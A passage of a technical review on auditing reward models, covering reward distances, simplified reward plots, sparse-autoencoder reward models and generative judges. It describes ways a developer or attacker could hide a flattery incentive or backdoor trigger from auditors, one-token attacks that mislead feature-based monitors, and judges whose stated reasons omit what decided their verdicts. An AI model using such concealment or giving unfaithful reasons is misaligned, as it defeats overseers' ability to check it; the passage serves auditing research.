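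The second experiment used Reacher, a simulated robot arm that has to touch a target. Skalse and colleagues used sampling to estimate the STARC distance between the true reward and several others. On their scale, 0 means equivalent and 2 means opposite.

| Compared with the true reward | Estimated distance |
|---|---|
| The same reward with random shaping | 0.897 |
| A reward with a second, less valuable target | 1.257 |
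| A random reward | 1.378 |
| The opposite reward | 1.706 |

The order is right, but the shaped reward's distance should be exactly 0. Skalse and colleagues think the estimate was too high because the calculation sums absolute values, so errors accumulate instead of cancelling. They consider the overestimate acceptable for ranking rewards.

The problem is more serious for an auditor who has one reward model and wants to know whether it is safe. A distance of 0.9 could mean that the model is equivalent to the reference or quite different from it. The auditor could get a baseline by shaping the reference at random and measuring the shaped version's distance from the original, as this experiment did. But with a baseline of 0.9, a small hidden change could easily go unnoticed.

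### The need for a trusted reference

All these distances compare one reward function with another, so they can't show that a reward model is benign unless the auditor already has a benign reward function to compare it with. Researchers who build benchmarks usually know the true reward, but Gleave and colleagues acknowledge that such knowledge is rare elsewhere.

They suggest two ways around the problem. The first is for cases where the true reward is expensive to consult, as with careful human judgements. A developer can pay for those judgements once and train a proxy on them. EPIC distances obey the triangle inequality, so if the proxy is within 0.03 of the true reward and a new reward model is within 0.05 of the proxy, the new model is within 0.08 of the true reward. This saves money, but a small distance from the true reward can still hide a reward that is given only rarely.

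The other suggestion is to compare reward models trained with different methods or data and look for clusters. Gleave and colleagues reason that a large cluster is more likely to be correct because several methods reached similar results. That is reasonable if the models make independent mistakes, but they clearly don't in the case of flattery. Every reward model that *One Bias After Another* tested favored the user's wrong answer on a substantial share of questions, so a large cluster might share this preference. An attacker who tampered with a popular dataset could also affect many models at once.

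### Chatbots that give a single answer

The experiments above used grids, a maze and a robot arm. For a reward model that scores one complete answer, it follows from the definitions alone that canonicalizing does very little. The policy makes a choice only at the prompt x, and the conversation ends after the response y. If the final state has a potential of 0, shaping changes the score from r(x, y) to r(x, y) − Φ(x), so it can only add or subtract a constant for each prompt. Redistribution changes nothing either, because each response leads to a single outcome.

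The canonical form is then the score minus the average score for that prompt. In the Great Wall example, the four responses scored 2.1, 1.8, 0.4 and 0.1. If all four are equally common, the average is 1.1 and the canonical scores are 1.0, 0.7, −0.7 and −1.0. Agreement still adds 1.7 points and politeness 0.3. Removing the average is useful when comparing two reward models, because one may give higher scores to everything about a certain topic. But these constants affect neither the Bradley–Terry loss nor the trained policy, so they were already a poor place to hide an incentive.

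If each token counts as a separate step, shaping can move reward from one token to another, and canonicalizing would undo that. Reward models that give only one score, at the end of the response, have no per-token rewards to move.

Ignoring scale is riskier for chatbots than for robots. Multiplying all scores by 2 doesn't change which response is best, so the EPIC and STARC distances between the original and doubled scores are both 0. But RLHF normally includes a KL penalty, and doubling the scores has the same effect as halving that penalty's weight. In the earlier example, doubling the scores would raise the share of flattering answers from 58% to 88%. A developer who relied on either distance would have to compare the scale separately.

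The coverage distribution is the main concern. Take the model that mainly rewards agreement and compare it with the one that mainly rewards politeness, which scores the same four responses 2.1, 0.4, 1.8 and 0.1. The EPIC distance between them depends on which responses the auditor includes:

| Responses in the comparison | EPIC distance |
|---|---|
| Only polite agreements and curt corrections | 0 |
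| The same, plus 1% curt agreements and 1% polite corrections | 0.10 |
| All four in equal numbers | 0.57 |

The models are the same in every row. With the narrowest coverage, a reward for flattery is indistinguishable from a reward for politeness, as it was for the reviewer who only read examples.

Covering all possible text evenly isn't realistic. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, an even spread over 20-token answers would require a K of up to about 10¹⁰², and almost every sample would be gibberish. The starting policy's responses are a more sensible choice, especially if the developer doesn't plan to train the policy very hard. Keeping the best of 16 responses, for example, can make an answer at most 16 times as likely, such as raising it from 1% to 16%. Reinforcement learning has no such fixed limit, although a strong KL penalty discourages large increases.

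## Plots of a simplified reward function

EPIC and STARC need a trusted reward function for comparison. Jenner and Gleave developed a method for auditors who don't have one. It searches for the simplest reward function equivalent to the one being audited, then plots it for a person to inspect.

In small grids, the method made confusing rewards readable again. But a plot can still look harmless if the harmful reward lies on a path the plot doesn't show, is small enough to be mistaken for noise, or affects how a policy learns without changing which policy is best.

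### How the method works

Jenner and Gleave count two reward functions as equivalent if potential shaping turns one into the other. Among all the equivalents r̂ of a reward function r, they look for the one with the lowest cost:

r′ = argmin J(r̂).

J is low when a reward function is easy to read, and argmin selects the candidate with the lowest J. Every potential Φ gives a valid candidate, r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), so the search only has to adjust Φ. In grids, Φ is a table with one number per square, and in larger tasks it is usually a small neural network. The method uses only r's scores, so it also works on a reward model whose internals are secret.

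Jenner and Gleave tried two costs. The sparsity cost is the average size of the rewards:

J_sparse = E[f(r(s, a, s′))].

The smoothness cost is the average change in reward from one step to the next:

J_smooth = E[f(r_now − r_next)].

Here r_now and r_next are the rewards for two consecutive transitions, E averages over a chosen set of transitions, and f(x) is either |x| or log(1 + |x|). If the sparsity cost is low, most rewards are near zero and a reader can concentrate on the exceptions. If the smoothness cost is low, a reader can follow the trend instead of checking every step. With the logarithmic version, one large reward has a lower cost than several small ones with the same total.

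The disguised chatbot reward from the previous section gives 1.62 points for greeting the user, none for agreeing with a mistake and −2 for correcting it. If the four possible steps count equally, its sparsity cost with f(x) = |x| is (1.62 + 0 + 0 + 2)/4, or about 0.91. The original reward, which gives 2 points for agreeing and nothing for anything else, has a sparsity cost of 0.5. No equivalent reward has a lower sparsity cost, so the search would not return the disguised reward.

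### What the experiments found

The first tests used ten-by-ten grids. In each plot, every square has a circle showing the reward for staying there and four triangles showing the rewards for moving in each direction. The plot therefore shows the entire reward function, including the rewards for staying in each of the 100 squares and for the 360 moves between neighbouring squares.

One reward function, Goal, gave 1 point at a corner square and 0 elsewhere. Jenner and Gleave obscured it with three potentials: the distance to the goal, its negative, and random numbers. Simplifying the result with either cost function recovered something close to the original each time. They also used a reward function called Path, which rewarded following a diagonal route to the goal.

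A simple equivalent was certain to exist in these tests because the researchers had started from one. Learned rewards were harder to simplify. Those learned from preference comparisons still looked very noisy after preprocessing, although the goal was often somewhat easier to see. Those learned from an expert's demonstrations differed even more from the true reward, and shaping couldn't remove the difference. Jenner and Gleave conclude that the training had not produced a complicated but equivalent version of the true reward. A plot that stays messy after preprocessing is therefore a useful warning that the learned reward may differ from the true one.

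They also used mountain car, a standard task in which an underpowered car must rock back and forth to get out of a valley. It has infinitely many transitions, so they plotted the reward over time during five episodes of expert driving. They trained one reward model on comparisons based on the true reward, and another on comparisons based on a version of it shaped to imitate people who give credit for progress toward a goal.

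Preprocessing made both curves considerably simpler, especially the one from shaped comparisons, but noise remained. The same method produced clean curves from simple shaped versions of the true reward, so the noise probably comes from errors in the learned models.

Human feedback may also contain errors that shaping can't undo. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) studies feedback from people who confuse what they want with what helps them get it, and proves that in a small example even slight confusion can produce a severely misaligned reward. Preprocessing wouldn't repair such a reward, and it shouldn't, because a plot of the repaired reward would hide a real mistake.

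### Rewards off the drawn path

A large hidden reward in one of the grids would appear as a bright triangle or circle, but in mountain car it might not appear at all. For example, a reward model could give 1,000 points for parking halfway up the wrong slope, and the plot would look the same if the expert never parked there.

Preprocessing adds a problem of its own, because in mountain car the search chose its potential using the same kind of transitions that the plot shows. Suppose an auditor draws only conversations in which the chatbot agrees with the user's mistake. The search can pick a potential of 1.62 at the start, 1.8 after the greeting and 2 after the question. With γ = 0.9, the rewards become:

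- greeting: 0 + 0.9 × 1.8 − 1.62 = 0
- question: 0 + 0.9 × 2 − 1.8 = 0
- agreeing: 2 − 2 = 0

The plot is a flat line at zero, which is as sparse and smooth as possible. The incentive now appears only as a 2-point penalty for correcting the user, which the plot doesn't include.

The same thing can happen on any path that never visits a state twice, because if each state's potential equals the discounted sum of the rewards still to come, every reward on the path becomes zero. Jenner and Gleave's curves didn't go flat, perhaps because their small networks couldn't represent such a potential exactly. A larger network might produce a cleaner plot by erasing more of the reward. An auditor can reduce this risk by fitting the potential on a much wider range of behaviour than the plot shows.

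Another remedy is to show what would have happened off the policy's path. Wehner, Oliehoek and Cavalcante Siebert (2024), in *Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories*, take part of a policy's path, create an alternative that branches off from it, and show the average reward for each. They tested this in a simulated burning building, with a neural network standing in for a human reader. After training on 800 such pairs, the network's predictions for new paths correlated with the real rewards at 0.60 at most.

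These branches can reveal rewards that the original path misses, but even with the better of the two search methods they averaged only about three steps. That method also skipped any action that the policy took with a probability of 0.3% or less, so a reward behind such an action would stay hidden.

### Several equally simple pictures

Jenner and Gleave suggest simplifying a reward function using several measures of simplicity and showing the user all the results. This is sensible, since no single formula captures what makes a reward function readable. But it also lets a dishonest presenter choose which of several accurate plots to show.

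Even one cost can leave a choice. These three versions of the chatbot's reward are equivalent:

| What the chatbot does | Version A | Version B | Version C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greets the user | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Asks a question | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Agrees with the mistake | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Corrects the mistake | 0 | −1 | −2 |
| Sparsity cost, absolute value | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Sparsity cost, logarithmic | 0.27 | 0.35 | 0.27 |

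Version A plainly rewards flattery. Version C only penalizes corrections, which a presenter could describe as teaching the chatbot not to argue with users. The logarithmic cost rules out version B but doesn't distinguish between A and C.

Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, describe the same ambiguity when an agent moves from A to B, since the agent may like B or dislike A. They note that researchers generally don't agree on how to choose among rewards that explain the same behaviour. Their method picks the reward that changes least often over time or uses the fewest features.

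In the chatbot example, an auditor can avoid the problem by comparing the rewards for agreeing and correcting, which differ by 2 points in every version. If the two actions led to different states, the auditor would also have to count the rewards that follow.

The colour scale can also hide an incentive. *MAVRL* (2026) plots learned rewards on ten-by-ten grids, using colour for the estimated reward and the size of each square for how certain the estimate is. Showing the uncertainty helps a reader judge which differences to take seriously. But the paper also rescales the rewards for each type of feedback, and on such a scale one enormous reward can make all the others look alike. Someone could hide a moderate incentive by adding a huge, harmless reward where the policy can't reach it.

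### Small incentives that look like noise

A reader could easily mistake a small incentive for noise that remains after preprocessing. Measuring the reward again wouldn't help tell them apart, because the noise is part of the learned function, which normally gives a transition the same score every time.

Small rewards matter most when a policy can collect them repeatedly. Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026), in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, trained agents to cross nine-by-nine grids and reach a goal worth up to 1 point. Some agents also got a bonus of at most 0.118 points for each move toward the goal, and lost nothing for moving away. Going back and forth between two squares takes six actions, including turns, so an agent that did this forever could earn about

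0.118 / (1 − 0.99⁶) ≈ 2.0.

None of the 20 agents trained with this bonus learned the task, and in testing they went in loops in almost every episode. Potential shaping cannot remove a bonus like this, because it adds almost nothing to the total reward over a closed loop. The bonus would therefore remain in a preprocessed plot, but it would look faint next to a goal worth 1 point, and noise of a similar size could hide it.

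Xu (2025) proves in *The Policy Cliff* that if two actions are exactly tied, an arbitrarily small change in the reward can switch the best policy from one action to the other. Xu also proves that adding a bonus for randomness makes the policy change gradually instead.

The KL penalty in RLHF has a similar effect. In the ideal case, training multiplies a response's original probability by e^(βr), where a larger β means a weaker penalty. At β = 2, a hidden reward advantage of 0.01 points therefore multiplies the response's odds by only e^0.02, or about 1.02. Hiding an incentive in noise therefore works better in tasks with many repeated steps than in a chatbot's single answers.

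### Shaping that changes what a policy learns

Equivalent rewards have the same best policies, but training may not find them. Jenner and Gleave acknowledge that shaping can make a good policy easier or harder to find, so a policy trained on the original reward may not behave as a reader would expect from the simplified version. They expect this to matter most in tasks where training is difficult.

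*Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, describes a result that helps explain why. If a learner keeps a table of estimates of how good each state is, shaping is equivalent to changing the estimates it starts with. Enough training can correct those estimates, but a learner that stops training early may still act on them.

Khabibullaev and Dandekar measured the effect in a grid where agents had to find the one gap in a line of lava. They used a potential that rises from −1 at the start to 0 at the goal, based on the straight-line distance to the goal. The potential also has to be 0 when an episode ends in lava, so halfway to the goal, stepping into lava earns a bonus of about 0.5 points, while the best step toward the goal earns about 0.12.

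Dying is never the best policy, because the discounted bonuses add up to the same total whether the agent dies or reaches the goal. But in the first 500,000 of 3 million training steps, 53% of episodes ended in lava with this shaping, compared with about 23% without it.

Shaping the reward with a potential based on the shortest path around obstacles helped agents learn the lava task faster. But in an easier task with a wall instead of lava, 3 of the 10 agents with this shaping and a narrow view failed to learn, while all 10 without shaping succeeded. The sample is too small to rule out chance, and the researchers couldn't explain the failures.

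Khabibullaev and Dandekar didn't preprocess these rewards, but the method implies that ideal preprocessing would remove the shaping. An auditor would see a plain reward for reaching the goal in every case, with no sign that one version sends beginners into lava.

Shaping doesn't always have a noticeable effect. *When a Correct Reward Is Not Enough* (2026) trained five pairs of networks to play a trading game, using shaping for one network in each pair. The average payoff was 1.57 higher with shaping, but the 95% interval ran from −5.00 to 8.14, so the true effect could be zero or negative.

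Someone might be able to use shaping to plant a bad habit. The detour into flattery from the previous section, which earns 90 points and then loses 100, is pure shaping at γ = 0.9, so a simplified plot could leave it out. A policy that learned about the gain sooner than the loss might still be flattering people when training stopped. No one appears to have tested such an attack. Plotting the original reward beside the simplified one would be an easy precaution, since the 90 points would be hard to miss.

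### Whether people would notice

No published study seems to have planted a harmful incentive in a reward function and tested whether people could find it in a plot of the preprocessed function. Jenner and Gleave didn't test their plots on other readers.

The closest evidence comes from *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025), which asked people to pick the reward functions that would improve a policy. People who saw only the reward functions succeeded 65% of the time on average, and 55% of them did no better than chance. Also showing people a score for how well each reward function was aligned raised the average to 93%. Many participants struggled even though nobody had tried to mislead them. Simplified plots might be easier to read than the reward functions in this study.

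### Simplifying a language reward model

Nobody can plot every transition for a chatbot. Christian and colleagues came closest by scoring every possible one-token answer, but the scores depended considerably on how they framed the prompt. Preprocessing doesn't help much either, because shaping can only add the same constant to the scores of all answers to a given prompt.

In *Interpreting Black Box Reward Models*, Sodhi, Li and colleagues (2026) turn reward models at OpenAI into simpler written grading instructions, or rubrics. One language model writes a rubric, another uses it to compare pairs of answers, and training favors rubrics that lead to the same choices as the reward model. For a reward model trained on the preferences of people similar to ordinary ChatGPT users, the rubrics agreed with it on about 76% of new comparisons.

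A leading rubric for that model had a harmless-sounding category called "Tone, Affinity & Adaptiveness", but its list of biases included "Taking the user's premise as valid rather than questioning it." Sodhi and colleagues recognized this as mild flattery and warned that further training could amplify it. The method exposed a real incentive that an auditor would want to find, but someone could have obscured it by publishing only the categories.

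A shaped reward is exactly equivalent to the original, but a rubric only approximates it. At 76% agreement, the rubric gives the wrong verdict on about a quarter of comparisons. Training also does little to favor rubrics that include a rare preference. If a hidden incentive decides 1% of comparisons, leaving it out lowers agreement by at most one percentage point.

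## Reward models built from labelled features

Researchers can build a reward model whose explanation is part of its calculation, instead of approximating a finished model with a written rubric. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) introduces SARM, which computes each score by adding up contributions from features with English labels, such as "ethical considerations". The contributions always add up to the exact score, but the labels are less reliable because a language model inferred them from samples of text.

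Splitting a score into named parts predates SARM. Some reward models from 2024, such as ArmoRM, predict ratings on human-chosen dimensions like helpfulness and verbosity, then combine them in a weighted sum. This requires many expensive human ratings, and a high helpfulness score doesn't show what in the response produced it. SARM needs only ordinary preference comparisons, and its features are much narrower.

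### How sparse autoencoders work

Each layer of a language model represents every token of text as a list of numbers, called activations. The individual numbers are hard to interpret because networks seem to store more concepts than the list has numbers, by spreading each concept over many numbers that other concepts also use.

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that tries to pull these concepts apart. Its encoder turns the activations x into a much longer list z, in which nearly every entry is zero. Its decoder then tries to rebuild x from z. In the version that SARM uses,

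z = TopK(W_enc(x − b)) and x̂ = W_dec z + b,

where W_enc, W_dec and b are learned, and TopK keeps the k largest entries and sets the rest to zero. Training minimizes ‖x − x̂‖², the squared error in the rebuilt activations. Each entry of z is a feature. Since only k features can be active at once, researchers hope that each will come to stand for a single concept, but nothing in the training objective requires this.

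### How SARM computes a score

SARM starts from Llama 3 language models with 3 billion and 8 billion parameters. Zhang, Shi and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder on activations from halfway through each model, using about a billion tokens of web text. They used only the activations at the last token of each sentence, which they expected to reflect the whole sentence. The larger model's autoencoder has 65,536 features, and at most 192 can be active at a time.

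They then removed every layer above that point, froze the encoder, and added a linear head, which gives each feature a weight. They trained the head and the layers beneath the encoder on about 80,000 preference comparisons, using the usual Bradley–Terry loss. The score depends only on the features active at the last token of the response:

r = Σ zᵢwᵢ.

Finally, they ran the trained model on a separate set of responses, collected texts that activated each feature, and asked GPT-4o to describe the pattern. These are some of the results:

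| Feature | Label | Weight | One of the texts that activated it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 58353 | Calculations and programming | +0.000801 | "This approach promotes code reusability and modularity" |
| 60427 | Ethical considerations | +0.000706 | "Never ask for sensitive information via email or text message." |
| 13950 | Derogatory and offensive | −0.000828 | "And if you die, don't say I didn't warn you." |

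The design didn't make SARM less accurate than competing models. On RewardBench 2, which tests whether a reward model prefers better responses, the version built from the larger Llama model scored 73.6, compared with 72.3 for GPT-4.1, 71.8 for a conventional reward model called Skywork, and 66.5 for ArmoRM. The two versions built from the smaller model scored 62.5 and 64.2. Conventional models have since scored higher, and *Preference Instability in Reward Models* reports 87.0 for a later Skywork model.

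However, benchmark accuracy is weak evidence that the features mean anything. When Zhang, Shi and colleagues replaced the trained encoder with a randomly initialized layer of the same size, the model still scored 68.4. That model's rewards would also be exact sums, and GPT-4o could presumably have labelled its features too.

They also tried steering SARM by changing a weight. They found the feature most strongly associated with safe responses, multiplied its weight by a constant, and scored the RewardBench 2 responses again. Scores for good responses to safety prompts rose clearly, while the distribution of other scores hardly changed.

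This is useful for a developer who wants to adjust a reward model without retraining it. But the formula already guarantees that changing wᵢ affects only responses that activate feature i. The experiment added evidence that a feature chosen for activating on safe responses in one dataset also activates on safe responses in another. It didn't test any English label. A feature that detected apologetic refusals would probably have passed the same test, since many safe responses contain one.

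### A correct sum with a wrong label

The exact sum is an advantage over explanations that researchers add to a finished reward model. *IR³* (2026), for example, uses a sparse autoencoder to produce a similar "reward scorecard" for a reward function inferred from a policy. An autoencoder never reconstructs the activations perfectly, and whatever it leaves out can affect the score without appearing on the scorecard. *IR³* therefore trains its autoencoder to keep errors small in the direction that matters for the reward.

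These errors can be large. In *SteerRM*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) replaced reward models' activations with an autoencoder's reconstruction of them. Even in the ten layers where the reconstruction was good, this changed the scores by 0.65 to 1.14 points, depending on the layer. SARM avoids the problem because its head takes the features directly as input.

The exact sum doesn't make the labels true, though. Suppose a model like SARM scores two answers to the user who thinks the Great Wall is visible from the Moon. The weights here are invented, and larger than SARM's to keep the numbers readable:

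| Label | Weight | Activation, polite agreement | Points | Activation, polite correction | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethical considerations | 0.5 | 3.4 | 1.7 | 0 | 0 |
| Courtesy | 0.3 | 1 | 0.3 | 1 | 0.3 |
| Complete answer | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Total | | | 2.1 | | 0.4 |

The first feature responds to text that affirms the reader. Most of the texts GPT-4o saw were advice about respecting other people, so it labelled the feature "ethical considerations". Every number in the table is correct, but a reviewer would conclude from the label that the agreeing response won because it was more ethical, when the reward model actually gave it 1.7 points for flattery.

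A developer who wanted to steer the chatbot toward more ethical answers might double the first weight. That would widen the gap between the answers from 1.7 points to 3.4, and training would make the chatbot flatter people more often.

SARM's real "ethical considerations" feature shows a hint of this. Zhang, Shi and colleagues print three texts that activated it, and one is "If you have any other questions or requests, feel free to ask." This is a polite closing line unrelated to ethics. Three texts are far too few to show that the feature rewards friendliness, but they make the label look doubtful.

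### Labels inferred from samples

*SteerRM* describes a clearer case, in which a feature of a public autoencoder for Llama 3.1 was labelled "sections highlighting key features or attributes of items or concepts". The examples that activate it most strongly show that it responds to the pairs of asterisks that make text bold. On a scorecard, the label would suggest that a reward model rewarded well-organized content, when it actually rewarded bold type.

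The bad label did no harm in that study because Sun and colleagues had found the feature by comparing formatted responses with plain copies. They switched off ten such features in each of six reward models. On average, accuracy rose by 7.3 points where the wrong answer was better formatted and fell by 5.1 points where the right answer was. The method also worked for politeness in the one model they tested. Adding polite phrases to the worse answers had lowered its accuracy from 65.5% to 61.0%, and switching off the politeness features raised it to 66.0%.

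A label can also describe the subject of the texts when the feature responds to something else they share. Nagilla, Manta and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound*, trained an autoencoder on 1,000 high-reward and 1,000 low-reward pieces of reasoning. Some features separated the two groups well, but mostly by whether the answer was complete. For example, 99% of the high-reward texts had a boxed final answer, compared with 69% of the low-reward ones. The study was small, but SARM's "calculations and programming" feature may also respond to completeness, since two of the three texts printed for it end with a boxed answer.

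Researchers usually check a label by having another language model use it to predict which new texts will activate the feature. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) found that this test is too easy. They trained autoencoders whose features had to stay close to random directions. The labels for these features predicted activations with 88% accuracy, compared with 90% for an ordinary autoencoder. Half of the test texts were random ones that didn't activate the feature, so a label only had to be roughly right. A test like this would rarely show whether a feature responds to respect or to flattery.

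Many features can also have the same label. McCann (2026, *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*) examined 722 features that human experts had labelled and found that 82% shared a label with at least one other. The label "plural nouns" applied to 101 features. On a reward scorecard, two features labelled "supportive tone" could have opposite weights, and a reader couldn't tell from the labels which one activates on flattery.

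McCann proposes a harder test, in which a judge uses the label to tell texts that activate the feature from texts that activate a similar feature. A label that fits both equally well scores about 50%. The test needs roughly 32 times as many calls to the judge as the usual test, and McCann hasn't yet tried it. It seems well worth the extra calls for the few dozen features that matter most to a reward model.

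Which features an autoencoder learns may depend on chance. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) trained autoencoders repeatedly from different random starting points. About 64% of features reappeared in other runs when 64 were active at a time, 56% when 128 were active, and almost none when 256 were. SARM uses 144 or 192 active features, but their stability might differ because the models and data do. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) reports that labels for unstable features are less accurate, and more often describe spelling or punctuation than how words are used.

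A dishonest developer could exploit this by training ten autoencoders, building ten reward models that score about equally well, and publishing the one with the most reassuring labels. This would be X hacking, even though all the published sums would be correct.

### Features that change during training

Reward training can change the layers beneath SARM's frozen encoder. Each feature still responds to the same pattern of activations, but different texts may now produce that pattern. The Bradley–Terry loss only measures how well the rewards predict preferences, so a feature for respectful language could come to detect agreement if that improves the predictions.

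Chopra (2026), in *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, measured this kind of change in a small language model, Gemma 3 1B. Chopra trained copies of the model on different tasks and passed their activations through an autoencoder made for the original. A cosine similarity of 1 means that the training changed nothing except perhaps the overall size:

| Training task | Activations, middle layer | Features, middle layer | Activations, late layer | Features, late layer |
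|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judging whether one sentence follows from another | 0.992 | 0.830 | 0.960 | 0.557 |
| Mathematics | 0.993 | 0.909 | 0.968 | 0.708 |
| Refusing harmful requests | 0.996 | 0.883 | 0.980 | 0.707 |

So activations that look almost unchanged can contain quite different features. Some of this is expected, because a small change can push a feature across its activation threshold. The figures also don't show how many labels had become wrong. SARM's encoder sits in the middle of the network, where the changes were smaller.

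In *SteerRM*'s tests on real reward models, autoencoders made for the original Llama 3.1 fitted well in layers 0 to 9, but their errors grew by orders of magnitude in later layers. Sun and colleagues attribute this to reward training. SARM's encoder is in about the sixteenth layer of the larger model, beyond the layers where those autoencoders fitted well. The comparison isn't exact, since SARM's lower layers were trained with the encoder already in place, but nothing in that training required the features to keep their old meanings.

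Zhang, Shi and colleagues reduced the problem by writing the labels after reward training. A developer who continues to train the model would need to write them again, but could easily reuse the old ones by mistake or to cheat. For example, someone could publish accurate labels, then retrain the lower layers so that flattery activates the feature labelled "ethical considerations".

One possible defence is to directly limit how much features change during training. *From Weights to Features* (2026) uses a frozen autoencoder to measure and limit how far each feature moves from its original value. The method is meant to stop language models from losing old skills, so its effect on reward labels is unknown. It also measures the average change on a chosen set of texts, so a feature could behave differently on other texts undetected.

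### Contributions that nobody reads

GPT-4o can label a feature only if some of the available texts activate it. Zhang, Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they obtained fewer interpretable features than the autoencoder contains, partly because some features almost never activate and their set of responses was limited. An unlabelled feature can still have a large weight. A feature that activates only when a prompt contains a secret phrase will remain unlabelled if the labelling texts don't include that phrase.

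*Preference Instability in Reward Models* shows that features can help find such triggers under favourable conditions. The researchers trained a classifier to tell comparisons with the trigger word from ordinary ones. The classifier was 92.7% accurate when it used features from a reward model with a planted backdoor, compared with 54.3% when it used the raw activations. Suppressing the features that the trigger activated most restored the right preference in 95.1% of the affected comparisons. But the researchers chose those features using examples that contained the trigger, which an auditor wouldn't have.

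Even if every feature had a good label, few people would read 192 contributions for each response. In the Great Wall example, suppose agreeing with the user adds 0.017 points through each of 100 features, for a total of 1.7. A report listing the ten largest contributions would show courtesy at 0.3 points and "complete answer" at 0.1, then eight tiny amounts that look like noise.

This could happen without tampering. Korznikov and colleagues tested autoencoders on artificial data made from 3,200 known concepts. The type that SARM uses recovered 99.9% of the concepts when all were equally common. When some were much rarer than others, as in real text, it recovered only 43% and mostly missed the rare ones. A concept without its own feature can influence a reward only through features that stand for other things.

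Someone could also spread an incentive across many features on purpose, since the training loss depends only on the total. A simple calculation of how much of the score difference the listed features explain would expose this. In the example, the courtesy and "complete answer" features contribute equally to the agreement and the correction, so the ten listed features explain only 0.136 of the 1.7-point difference between them, or 8%. Reporting this percentage would at least warn the reader that most of the explanation was missing.

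### Changing the features with one word

The features that an auditor sees may depend heavily on small details of wording. Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*, using Gemma 2 models with 2 billion and 9 billion parameters and Llama 3 8B. They changed or added a single token in short texts, including harmful requests, news headlines and film reviews. Depending on the test, they tried to make the active features as different as possible from the original ones, to match the features of an unrelated text, or to switch a particular feature on or off.

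Most of the attacks worked. In the main experiment, which used harmful requests and the larger Gemma model, one token could reduce the overlap with the original set of active features to roughly 20–30%, or nearly double the overlap with an unrelated, harmless request. The attacks could manipulate more than 60% of the selected features individually, and about 90% when the aim was to switch them off. They consistently failed to switch on the features that were initially least active, probably because many of those never activate on anything.

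The language models themselves were much less affected. Simple classifiers that read the raw activations could still detect, for example, that a request was harmful, and the share they missed rose by at most 4.5 percentage points. A monitor that relied on the features could therefore be misled about a text that the model still represented correctly.

Ordinary rewording also changes which features are active. Replacing one word with a synonym left about 66–73% of the active features in place, although it never switched the individually selected features on or off. Li and colleagues don't see their results as a case against sparse autoencoders, and suggest using attacks like theirs to filter out unreliable features.

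In these experiments, the autoencoder was only used to observe the language model, whereas SARM's score depends on the features. A word that changes the features will therefore usually change the score too, unless its effects cancel out. This makes it somewhat harder to alter the explanation unnoticed. But it also means that if a stray word activates a feature with a large weight, the reward model actually rewards that word, and a policy could learn to use it even without an attacker.

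## Reward models that write out their reasons

A generative reward model is a language model that reads a prompt and two responses, writes its reasons for preferring one, and then gives a verdict. It writes this explanation itself, whereas SARM depends on another model for its labels.

Anyone can read these reasons, and many sound sensible. But developers usually train generative reward models only to give the right verdict, so the reasons can drift away from the ones people would give. Rewarding good reasons as well brings them closer to people's reasons and seems to improve the verdicts too. This training doesn't guarantee that the reasons produced the verdict, and it could teach a reward model to give respectable reasons for a preference for flattery.

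### Right verdicts with the wrong reasons

In the usual training, a generative reward model earns 1 point if its verdict matches the annotator's choice and 0 if it doesn't. As Sun, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Judging the Justification*, point out, its expected reward is then

π(v* | x, y_A, y_B),

the probability that it gives the correct verdict v* for a prompt x and two responses. The reasons don't appear in the formula. Two reward models that are right equally often earn the same reward, even if one checks facts and the other counts bullet points. With only two options, a coin toss would be right half the time.

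Writing the reasons before the verdict helps less than one might expect, because the model also bases its verdict on everything else it has read, including the two responses. It may lean from the start toward the response that agrees with the user, then write reasons that fit.

Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Who Never Admits*, tested whether judges' reasons mention what changed their verdicts. They asked six language models to choose between two texts and briefly explain the choice. Each text had an irrelevant label, for example that someone wrote it in 2025 or in 1950. The researchers then swapped the labels and asked again. They used 100 pairs of factual answers and 100 pairs of stories, and measured how much the swap changed the share of cases in which the judge chose the first text. These are some of the results:

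| Judge | Labels | Texts | Change in choices | Reasons that mention the label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | Written in 2025 or 1950 | Stories | 71 points | 0% |
| Qwen3-235B | Educated or uneducated author | Stories | 74 points | 13% |
| GPT-4o | Written in 2025 or 1950 | Factual answers | 30 points | 0% |
| Qwen3-235B | Written in 2025 or 1950 | Factual answers | 32 points | 57% |
| Qwen3-235B | Black or white author | Factual answers | 3 points | 46% |

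The first row is the most worrying because the date decided most of Claude 3 Haiku's verdicts on stories, and nobody could have learned this from its reasons. The last row shows the opposite mismatch, in which the reasons often mentioned a label that hardly affected the choice.

Counting how often a model mentions a hint is a crude test of faithfulness. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning a hint, and notes that a model may restate a hint only to reject it. Software that looks for acknowledgements also makes mistakes. When one of the paper's two detectors reported one, human annotators agreed only 36% of the time.

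The judge models in this experiment are fairly old, and the answer format listed the choice before the reason, so they probably gave their verdict before explaining it. Generative reward models write the reasons first, so the reasons could influence the verdict.

### Comparing a model's reasons with people's

To tell good reasons from bad ones automatically, a developer could compare a model's reasons with those of human experts. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) made this comparison in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, a study from Alibaba's Qwen team. They started from HelpSteer3, a public dataset in which annotators choose between two responses and explain why.

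GPT-5 split each human explanation into atomic reasons, which are specific points that stand on their own. It discarded vague remarks and merged duplicates. The researchers kept 1,000 cases with three to seven reasons each. Models then listed their own reasons and gave a verdict, and another language model scored from 0 to 1 how well each of those reasons matched each human one.

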